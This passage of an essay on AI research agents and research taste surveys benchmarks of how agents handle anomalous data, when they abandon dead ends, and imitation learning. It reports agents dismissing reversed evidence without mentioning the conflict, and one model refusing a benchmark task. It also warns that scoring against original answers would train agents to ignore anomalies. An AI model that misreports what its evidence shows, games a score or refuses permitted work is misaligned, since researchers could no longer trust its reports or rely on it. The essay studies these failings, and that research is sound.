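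Agents based on three Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% when they had no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Harmless edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

Keeping the old answer can be sensible. A biologist who found a famous marker gene in the wrong type of cell would suspect the file, just as physicists suspected OPERA's clocks. But she would report the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned one. The agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary. Replacing gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions raised the share of runs that followed a reversal from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore usually read the evidence, but what they already knew about the genes had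 probably overridden it.

The agents partly noticed the problem. Each had to report whether the data supported its answer, and those that kept the old answer after a reversal claimed full support only 13% of the time, against 84% for those that followed the data. The benchmark still scored runs against the original answers, so nearly nine times out of ten, a run that followed the reversed evidence scored below one that ignored it. Training an agent on such scores would teach it to disregard anomalies.

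Zhang and Li's agents had to choose an answer and could not collect new data. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Relation Therapeutics, let agents run experiments. Seven models had to identify the one hidden fault in simulated organisms with 20 invented genes. When an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result counted against G008, but the agent ran 14 more experiments and still concluded that G008 was the fault.

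To find the cause, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models finished records of experiments. When the record came with two possible faults and the results each would produce, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, this fell to between 51% and 74%. In terms of the microbiologist's table, they could compare the explanations once someone had filled in the chance of each result, but they often could not fill it in themselves. When two predictions differed by less than the measurement error, the models recognised that the result was uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time, a weakness related to the neglect of run-to-run variation in TasteVal. The organisms were artificial, though, and the study had no human researchers for comparison.

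AI agents sometimes dismiss an important anomaly and sometimes pursue it. In the unfinished study *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave agents data from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. One agent estimated that drag rose with roughly the 1.54th power of speed (the true figure was 1.6), but it chose the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because that was simpler. Another noticed that an orbit was slowly rotating, rejected Newton's inverse-square law, and recovered the altered law almost exactly.

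Larger surveys suggest that the problem is common, but they measure it less directly. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. A language model labelled the traces, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4o. The 26% figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that agents left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 60.8% of analyses across 100 research tasks.

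The test closest to the microbiologist's situation is also the weakest. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game in which agents proposed studies and received the results, some of them fake. An agent got credit for spotting a fake if it immediately asked to repeat the study. But many of the models did little better than chance at recognising the fakes even when shown them in isolation, so a failure to ask for a repeat may mean only that the fake was too plausible to detect.

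Zhang and Li provide the soundest evidence on whether agents act on unexpected data, but none of these tests measures the whole skill. A better test would mix real anomalies with errors in realistic proportions, give agents and experienced researchers the same limited budget for repeats and controls, and penalize both groups for pursuing errors and dismissing discoveries.

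## Choosing the next experiment and abandoning a dead end

After the fluid test, the microbiologist was convinced that something in the old flask protected the cells, and she set out to purify it. Each attempt took about ten working days and produced fluid that didn't protect them. After each failure she had to decide whether to try again and, if so, what to change. These decisions are smaller than choosing a problem, but a researcher makes many more of them and sees the results much sooner. They are also easier to test, and most of the recent evidence comes from experiments on AI systems.

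### When to stop

It makes sense to go on with a line of work as long as

chance of success × value of success > cost of continuing + net gain from the best alternative

All of these quantities lie in the future. The weeks the microbiologist has already spent do not count, because she cannot get them back. Her choice depends partly on what else she could do, so a promising line of work can become a dead end just because she thinks of a better one.

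Repeated failure also lowers the chance of success. Let *p* be the chance that her idea is sound, which here means that her method is capable of purifying the substance. Let *q* be the chance that a single attempt would succeed if the idea is sound. A failed attempt then changes *p* to

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*)

The numerator is the chance that the idea is sound but the attempt fails, and the denominator is the chance that the attempt fails for any reason. Each failure multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 1 − *q*.

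Suppose *p* starts at 60%, *q* is 20%, and success is worth 300 days of work to her, as before. An attempt takes ten days. If she spent those ten days on the search for mutants instead, she would expect a return worth 13 days of work, so another attempt at purification has to be worth more than that on average.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the method can work | Chance that the next attempt works | Average return from the next attempt |
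|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12.0% | 36 days |
| 2 | 49% | 9.8% | 29 days |
| 4 | 38% | 7.6% | 23 days |
| 6 | 28% | 5.6% | 17 days |
| 7 | 24% | 4.8% | 14 days |
| 8 | 20% | 4.0% | 12 days |

On these figures she should stop after the eighth failure, about four months in. The method would still have a one in five chance of working. She could remain confident that the substance exists, because the failures are mainly evidence against her method.

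The calculation covers only the next attempt, which is enough when each failure makes another attempt less promising. That may not be true of a beginner's first failures, because she may be improving. If practice raises *q*, an early attempt can be worth making even though it will probably fail.

Failures are informative only if a sound idea would probably have succeeded. If *q* were 5%, eight failures would lower *p* only from 60% to 50%. But she should never have started with those odds, because the first attempt would have had a 3% chance of working and an average return of nine days. If *q* were 80%, a single failure would lower *p* to 23%. The Glasgow physicists who tried 20 ways of hanging a piece of sapphire had a low *q*, since many small flaws could spoil a reading. They kept going because their trust in the Russian results gave them a high *p*.

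A researcher may therefore do better to look for an experiment with a higher *q* before trying again. The microbiologist could expose a little of the fluid to the salt and acid she uses for purification, then check whether it still protects cells. Suppose this takes five days, and that the fluid would still protect cells 80% of the time if the method can work and never if it can't. She would then learn about as much from one failure as from seven failed purifications, which take 70 days. To think of such a test, she has to ask which step is most likely destroying the substance, and the formula does not help with that.

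### Stopping too late and too early

People often let what they have already put into a project influence them, even though the rule is to ignore it. If the microbiologist stops, her four months of failed work will feel wasted, but if she tries again, they might still prove worthwhile. She may also have promised the substance to her colleagues at a group meeting or to a funder in a progress report, and stopping would then mean admitting publicly that she had chosen badly.

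The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated the effect of personal responsibility in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive who divides research and development money between two parts of a company. Some students chose which division got the first $10 million, while others inherited that choice from an imaginary predecessor. All of them then saw how the division had done and split another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

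Both groups saw the same accounts, so making the first choice must have led one group to invest more. The study cannot show that $13 million was too much, because a struggling division may need more investment. The students also made only one decision, with imaginary money, whereas a researcher gets repeated results and has colleagues who can argue with her.

A researcher can also persist by blaming each failure on a slip. If the microbiologist decides afterwards that the column was badly packed, she is treating *q* as close to zero for that attempt, which leaves *p* unchanged. She may be right once or twice. One safeguard is to write down before each attempt how likely it is to succeed if the method is sound, so that she can't lower the figure after seeing the result.

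She might also stop too early. She has tried the purification eight times and knows its problems, but she has not yet tried the mutant search, so the search may look better than it is. She may also mistake a weak test for a strong one and drop a sound idea after a failure that was little evidence against it.

Researchers probably get less correction for stopping too early than for persisting too long. They will eventually notice that a method is hopeless if they keep trying it, but may never find out that they abandoned a good one unless another laboratory makes it work. The detailed logs of AI agents make early stopping easier to study.

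### Measuring the choice of experiments

Ordinary tests of AI agents measure the skill of choosing an experiment together with the skill of carrying it out. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure only the choosing, by dividing the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes each experiment in words and can cancel it at any time. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor (GPU), and reports the results. One monitoring program sends back descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another stops the Coder from suggesting what to try next.

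The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that developers cannot train on them, but published one unused task as an example. In that task, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and its score depends on how well it predicts good-quality text in all nine. In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts with an equal share of unfiltered text for each language to measure the effect of any later filtering.

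Each run allows 40 hours of GPU time. The Researcher can think for as long as it likes within an overall limit of 120 hours. After each experiment it sees a score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many with recent experience at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They spent 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature beforehand and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline, a harder standard than the average expert's attempt.

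The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score ÷ GPU-hours the model needs to reach the same score

The two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If an expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, it is 0.25. Models far from the human level need an indirect comparison through other models, because one reference run cannot distinguish well between models that are all much weaker or all much stronger.

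Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its average cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts'. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier was almost the same when Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the remaining seven. Fable 5.1 reached 1.72 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but both confidence intervals include 1, so either model might be no better than the best experts.

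Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring speed, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Opus 5.5 improved on a naive first solution by only 14% more than the best experts did.

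The two trends can differ because scores tend to rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert gains ten points in the first 20 hours and one more in the next 20. A model that stays one point ahead reaches the expert's final score in half the time, which gives a multiplier of 2, but after 40 hours it has only 12 points to the expert's 11. The compute multiplier helps estimate how much hardware better choices would save, but a multiplier of 2 does not mean the model's results are twice as good.

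### How models and experts used their budgets

Some differences appear in the transcripts but not in the scores. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by repeating the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random elements, to measure how much the score varied. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new seed, so it could more easily mistake a chance increase in the score for a real improvement.

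Fable 5.1 also rarely dropped an idea midway. It proposed 24 experiments per run and cancelled 0.6 of them, while the experts proposed about 49 and cancelled 5.4. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled only when something was broken. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically tested one change at a time. An expert who tests five ideas separately can use the first result to decide whether the second is still worth trying, but a model that submits all five together can't.

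These habits may do less harm on TasteVal than elsewhere, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed tasks whose scores contain little noise. Fable 5.1 did at least roughly as well as the best experts despite these habits. The habits would matter more to the microbiologist, whose results vary from week to week for reasons she cannot see.

One variant encouraged more planning by preventing another model, Opus 5.0, from idling between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then often predicted numerical results and listed in advance the conditions under which it would end an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of about 1.3, and reached the same scores with 1.38 times less computing. The confidence interval for that factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may have been due to chance.

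A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same run. A simple strategy is to guess that each score will match the previous one. The models have closed about half the gap between this strategy and the best possible predictor, which would still make some errors because identical experiments can give different scores.

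Researchers seldom have a program that scores their work. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the practice data in versions of four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to about 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had not attempted these versions, so the lower figures come from comparing models without the scoring rule to people who had it. Both models nearly always built their own substitute tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

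Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original methods, using a language model to search the literature and classify 540 final submissions by how far they departed from published work. Some used a known recipe with new settings, many combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts. None contained a newly invented part, nor did any of the roughly 1,600 experiments examined from the most successful runs.

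The experts' submissions, like the models', contained no invented parts. Of the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% modified a known part, by the same classification. Forty hours on one GPU may reward competent recombination. The leading models matched experts without inventing anything, but this result does not show whether they could invent something when a problem required it.

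Separating the roles does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 achieved a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself. The main limitation is the choice of tasks. They all have a clear numerical score, scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the Researcher never has to judge whether the problem is worth solving. The per-task results also vary so widely that Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

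Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI's role in the company's own research, describes another project where a clear score helped. Agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

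### When there is no score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that tests with a fixed score leave out much of research, because an agent can raise its score without choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that it should start again. They were criticising benchmarks that came before TasteVal. The objection applies only partly to TasteVal, which requires the Researcher to abandon approaches that are not working. However, Jaffe and Sherburn accept a version of it and attribute most progress on TasteVal to shallow or moderate optimisation.

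Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tables of data fed to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

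The agents completed the engineering without human help, except for one software fault that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups, and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents abandoned their best ideas too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on one after five hours. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial data. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called the step from a few failures to that conclusion "a huge leap".

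The updating formula shows roughly how large the leap was. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the six approaches had a 30% chance of being sound, and that a small test would reveal a sound one 20% of the time. A failed test lowers the chance that its approach is sound from 30% to about 26%. If the approaches are independent and all six tests fail, the chance that at least one approach is sound falls only from 88% to 83%. Six weak tests can therefore all fail while at least one of the approaches is still likely to be sound.

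The agents dropped their good ideas early and kept working on poor ones. They could ask a separate AI reviewer to judge their drafts, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

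The instructions may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began testing a candidate on a larger scale only when most of the money was gone. It also ended with a negative result based on experiments that were too small.

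Opus 4.8 almost matched the best experts on TasteVal (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78), but in these two projects it produced papers that experts rejected without hesitation. A model can apparently make good choices when each result comes with a score, but much worse ones when it has to interpret the results itself. The comparison is rough because the projects also required writing, took longer, and differed in subject.

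Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. The original authors took months, and no human team tried to answer either question in six days, so the study does not show that people would have done better in the same time. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had become fixed on an early belief. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

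### Judging one step at a time

A run's final result depends on many decisions, so it is weak evidence of which ones were good. Researchers can test decisions one at a time, but then they need another way to decide what the right answer was.

In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used written rules to build RD-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 invented cases. Each case describes the state of a project. In some, the model must decide whether to stop, and in others, whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon the current direction. A very small model trained on such cases gave the expected answer to every stopping question and to 97% of those about direction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model without this training, did so for 66% and 26%.

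These results show that a small model can learn the rules, but not that the rules are good. On 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark, a separate model that had not seen the expected answers agreed with them on only 15, about as often as random guessing would. RD-Bench contains no real projects, so a model could get a perfect score on it and still give a working researcher bad advice about when to stop.

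Anthropic compared next steps suggested by Claude models with those its own researchers had taken. It searched records of the researchers' work with Claude from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a detour, such as following a wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. The models saw only what had happened before the detour and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the suggestion was better. Across 129 such moments, the judging model preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

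Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so almost any different suggestion had a good chance of looking better. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

A researcher does not know at the time whether she is about to take a detour. If Mythos Preview's suggestions were better than her own choices in 64% of the cases where she was about to go wrong and 20% of the cases where she was not, they would be better more than half the time overall only if she went wrong in over two-thirds of all her decisions. Experienced researchers seem unlikely to go wrong that often. The suggestions could still be useful as a second opinion if she could tell which ones were good.

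The judge belonged to the same family as the models it assessed. It had the result of the researcher's choice but had to predict the result of the model's alternative, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The improvement from 51% to 64% is easier to trust than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same selected moments. But it measures improvement at avoiding mistakes that Anthropic could identify only afterwards, and the records contain those mistakes alongside the researchers' good decisions.

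## What can be learned by imitating researchers' choices

Records of researchers at work, like the sessions that Anthropic searched for detours, can also serve as training data. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes as learning to map the expert's observations to her actions.

The decision records an imitator learns from have to include the options as well as the situation and the choice, because a choice is informative only when compared with its alternatives. The microbiologist's one-day fluid test reflects good judgment because she could have spent three weeks sequencing genomes. If the fluid test had been the only one she could run, an imitator would have learned nothing from her choice. The record doesn't need to include her reasons or whether the choice turned out well.

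### Copying a skill nobody has put into words

Suppose the microbiologist's notebooks cover 400 odd-looking flasks, with a photograph of each and a note of whether she followed it up or threw it away. She followed up 30 of the 40 crowded flasks and 18 of the other 360. If a student asked how she decides, she would say she follows up the ones that look interesting. A system trained on the notebooks would still copy a skill she has never put into words. Because the crowding is visible in the photographs, it would learn to follow up about 75% of crowded flasks and about 5% of the others.

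An essay on tacit knowledge on the blog Nintil gives a similar example from cooking. An experienced cook can tell when a quiche is done but may not be able to say how, beyond mentioning brownish patches and a certain smell. People can still pick up a sense of "done" by watching her make it repeatedly on video. The essay argues that this works when the skill involves something an observer can see, and that a video of someone meditating would not teach much.

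A video doesn't record smells, so a viewer can learn from it when to take a quiche out of the oven only if the quiche looks different when it smells done. To the viewer, a cook who went entirely by smell would seem to take quiches out at arbitrary moments.

### When the record lacks the cue

The same thing can happen with research problems. Suppose a researcher often has to choose between two problems that look equally promising on paper, but her methods can solve only one of them. Before each choice, she gets a private hint, such as a colleague's grimace when she mentions one of the problems at a conference. The hint points to the solvable problem 80% of the time, and she always follows it.

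If the record describes both problems and gives her choice but omits the hint, nothing in it predicts which problem she will pick. The best an imitator can do is give each problem a 50% chance, so when it chooses for itself it will be right half the time. A million more records of the same kind would not help. If the hint is available in a share *s* of cases, both in training and when the system makes its own choices, then

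imitator's success rate = 0.8*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)

If the system had the hint in half of the cases, it would be right 65% of the time. This would be true whether or not the researcher could have put the hint into words.

A hidden cue can also make an imitator overconfident. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box she opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what she knew. In those records, every opened box contains the prize. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

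The model's mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence. The expert's choice of box 1 shows that the prize is there, because she knew where it was. The model's choice shows nothing. Statisticians write do(*a*) for an action that someone imposes from outside, without the knowledge that normally leads to it:

P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½

The records show that the researcher could solve 80% of the problems she chose. An imitator that chooses problems at random will solve only half, but if it makes this mistake it will expect to solve 80%. Suppose that each attempt at a solvable problem has a 20% chance of success, as in the purification example. By the updating formula given there, the imitator would need six failed attempts at a problem before its confidence that the problem was solvable fell from 80% to about 50%, the correct starting value. At ten working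 days per attempt, that would take about three months.

Ortega and colleagues show that a model avoids the mistake if it updates its beliefs only on the results of its actions and not on the actions themselves. To do this, it needs to know what caused what in the records. The corrected model has the right level of confidence but still lacks the hint, so its first choice is right only half the time. With repeated play, it can learn from the results and eventually behave like the expert. This is less practical when each result takes two years rather than seconds.

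The problem also disappears if the hidden fact can be inferred from the observations. If the colleague's grimace left traces in the researcher's emails, for example, a system with access to them could work out what she knew.

### Copying the wrong cue

Recording more information can also make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues describe a system that learns to drive from a camera behind the driver's seat. The camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's behaviour very well. When it drives on its own, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started. A system that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car instead, and it drives well.

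The microbiologist's notebooks could cause a similar problem. She writes long entries about the flasks she has decided to follow up and a few words about the rest. A system trained on complete entries could learn that anomalies with long entries are important. It would predict her choices almost perfectly, even in notebooks it had never seen, but would be useless for a flask nobody had written about yet.

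Ordinary tests of prediction do not reveal the fault. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two systems. One received only the current view, and the other also received the car's recent path. The second system better predicted the demonstrator's held-out driving, but when the systems drove for themselves, it got only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average). A benchmark that scores models by their agreement with researchers' past decisions could likewise give a higher score to a model that is worse at research.

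A common version of the fault is to copy the expert's previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. The microbiologist tried again after each of her first seven failed purifications and stopped after the eighth. A system that always repeats the last decision would match seven of her eight decisions but would never abandon a dead end.

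De Haan and colleagues propose two remedies. Both begin by training the system to act on many different guesses about which cues matter. They then find the right guess either by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the system act and measuring how well it does. Asking could be easy in the laboratory. Someone could show the microbiologist the same flask with a long entry and with a short one, and ask each time whether she would keep the flask. If her answer stayed the same, she was not judging by the length of the entry.

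### Situations no expert was in

Even an imitator that relies on the right cues will sometimes make a mistake, which can put it in a situation that none of the demonstrations cover. The microbiologist always checks for contamination before purifying anything, so her records don't show what to do two months into purifying the product of a contaminant. An imitator that forgets the check once may end up in that situation. It would then have to extrapolate from quite different situations, and would be more likely to make further mistakes.

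Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose a system errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, and makes *T* decisions in a row. Because its mistakes affect later situations, their number can grow in proportion to *T*²ε, whereas it would average *T*ε if they had no such effect.

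For example, take a project with 50 decisions and an error rate of 1%. If the mistakes were independent, the system would make half a mistake per project on average. If every decision after its first mistake were also wrong, it would make about 11. Research is probably somewhere in between, because some mistakes, such as a badly chosen control, set the project back a day, while others, such as a badly chosen problem, affect every later decision.

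Ross and colleagues developed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to deal with this. The system acts, and the expert then says what she would have done in each situation it got into. The system trains again with her answers added to the data, and the process repeats. The method beat earlier ones at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

A doctoral supervisor does something similar when she looks at the mess a student has made and says what she would do next. Such advice can take much longer to give in research than in a game, where a player can say in a second which way to steer. A biologist may need an afternoon to understand a stranger's failed project before she can give useful advice. She may also have little idea what to do, since she has avoided such situations throughout her career.

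### Doing better than the people copied

The case for imitation is that a system may need to model an expert's judgment to predict what she writes. For example, a system can better predict the notebook line that follows "sixth flask still alive" if it can estimate how likely contamination is and how much the writer would care. This works only where the judgment affects the text, and the private hint in the earlier example affected nothing in the record except the choice itself.

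Chess gives some evidence that this happens. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human games from a public website. The models received only the written moves, without the board or the rules. Zhang and colleagues then mapped one model's internal states, and the map reflected which side was winning, although this is only a visual impression of what the model had learned.

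The study is better known for showing that a model can outperform everyone it learns to imitate. One chess model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and another from games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when playing against a standard chess program.

The models outplayed the players they imitated only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model that reproduces the experts' probabilities exactly can never beat the best expert, because it performs at the experts' average level. At a low temperature, the model instead picks the move that the experts collectively favour most. Weak players blunder in different ways, so this is often a good move.

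Suppose many researchers choose among four experiments, and each picks the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A system that copies these proportions will pick the best experiment 40% of the time, while one that always makes the most common choice will pick it every time.

But suppose a fashionable experiment attracts 45% of the choices and the best one still gets 40%. A system that follows the most common choice will then always be wrong. Following the majority also doesn't help when the system is missing a cue. In the case of the private hint, the researcher's choices look like an even split, so there is no majority to follow. In chess, a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its training data.

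In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more systematically when a model can outperform the experts it imitates. They invented a world of fictional facts and trained a small language model on text from simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

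Real people often have the same misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested a case in which each expert knew certain topics well and wrote mostly about those. The model could then be accurate even though every expert was ignorant about most topics. They proved that a model can outperform both of two experts only if each tends to write more about the questions she answers better than the other does. Scientific papers probably meet this condition fairly well, since researchers mostly publish in their own field.

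A model might also combine what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. If one expert knows who trained a certain chemist and another knows where that teacher worked, a model that has learned both facts may be able to infer where the chemist's teacher worked.

These results show that an imitator can be better than its teachers, but they apply less clearly to research taste. Thousands of players reach similar chess positions, while a researcher's decision about a sixth flask may have no close precedent. Errors in judging problems may also be less independent than chess blunders, because researchers in a field read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

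### Learning that goes on after training

A good researcher keeps learning, and imitation may not reproduce that. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes imagines a system like a language model watching a game-playing program improve from random moves to expert play. The program improves by changing its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, over a million rounds. The imitator learns from the whole history, then its developers freeze its weights. To imitate the program's progress from then on, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, although an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it.

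He believes that language models can imitate a person as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But he believes they cannot imitate the learning that takes him from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a new field.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors before understanding matrices, but the model can do only a limited amount of processing each time it produces a word. A human student would change as she read, and pages that confused her at first would make sense after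 a few weeks.

One commenter replied that the model could write itself notes that build on earlier ones, so it would not have to understand everything at once, and that further training could teach it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that the unchanged model would find the notes as unintelligible as the textbook. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require so much new understanding, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts.

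Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and Byrnes's claim is hard to test in other ways. Another commenter pointed out that models can already do programming tasks that take experts eight hours and involve navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do this without learning anything new. He may be right, but on that view almost any success on a familiar kind of task counts as recombination. His argument is most convincing for changes in understanding that take people years.

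Research taste changes over years. The machine-learning researcher agarriga stopped believing in Bayesian methods only after working on them for a long time. An imitator would recommend these methods or warn against them depending on whether it was trained on his early or later choices, but it would not necessarily revise its taste after years of disappointing results. Developers could retrain the imitator every year on new records, but it would then depend on human researchers continuing to work and learn, and it would always be somewhat behind them. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build systems that learn continually, but he points out that the learning would then come from the new algorithm, not from imitation.

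### Predicting what a research community will do

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how closely language models' research choices resemble those of whole research communities. Zhong and colleagues collected papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research. AI agents using six language models searched these papers and wrote over 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with what people in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

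One measure compares the works that a proposal and a paper cite. Their overlap is the number of older works that both cite, divided by the number that either cites. If each cites 30 works and they share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Each proposal's score is its overlap with the closest paper, and each paper's score is its overlap with the closest proposal. The final score combines the averages of these two sets of scores and is high only if both averages are high, so a set of proposals can't score well by closely imitating one small part of the field.

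The other measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach, and research plan. For each human paper, another model looks at the five most similar proposals and judges whether any of them matches the paper under each heading. A match on research plan counts for more than one on type of contribution because it is rarer. The score is the weighted share of the human papers' headings that at least one proposal matched.

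Perfect scores would be unrealistic because researchers don't all do the same thing, so Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another to get a human baseline. The papers averaged about 19% for citations and 12% for ideas. The agents reached about 26% of this baseline for citations and 18% for ideas, which means their proposals matched only about 2% of the content of the ideas in the human papers.

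Larger sets of proposals and more information about the field did not help much. Possible exposure to the 2026 papers in training did not help much either, and the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones.

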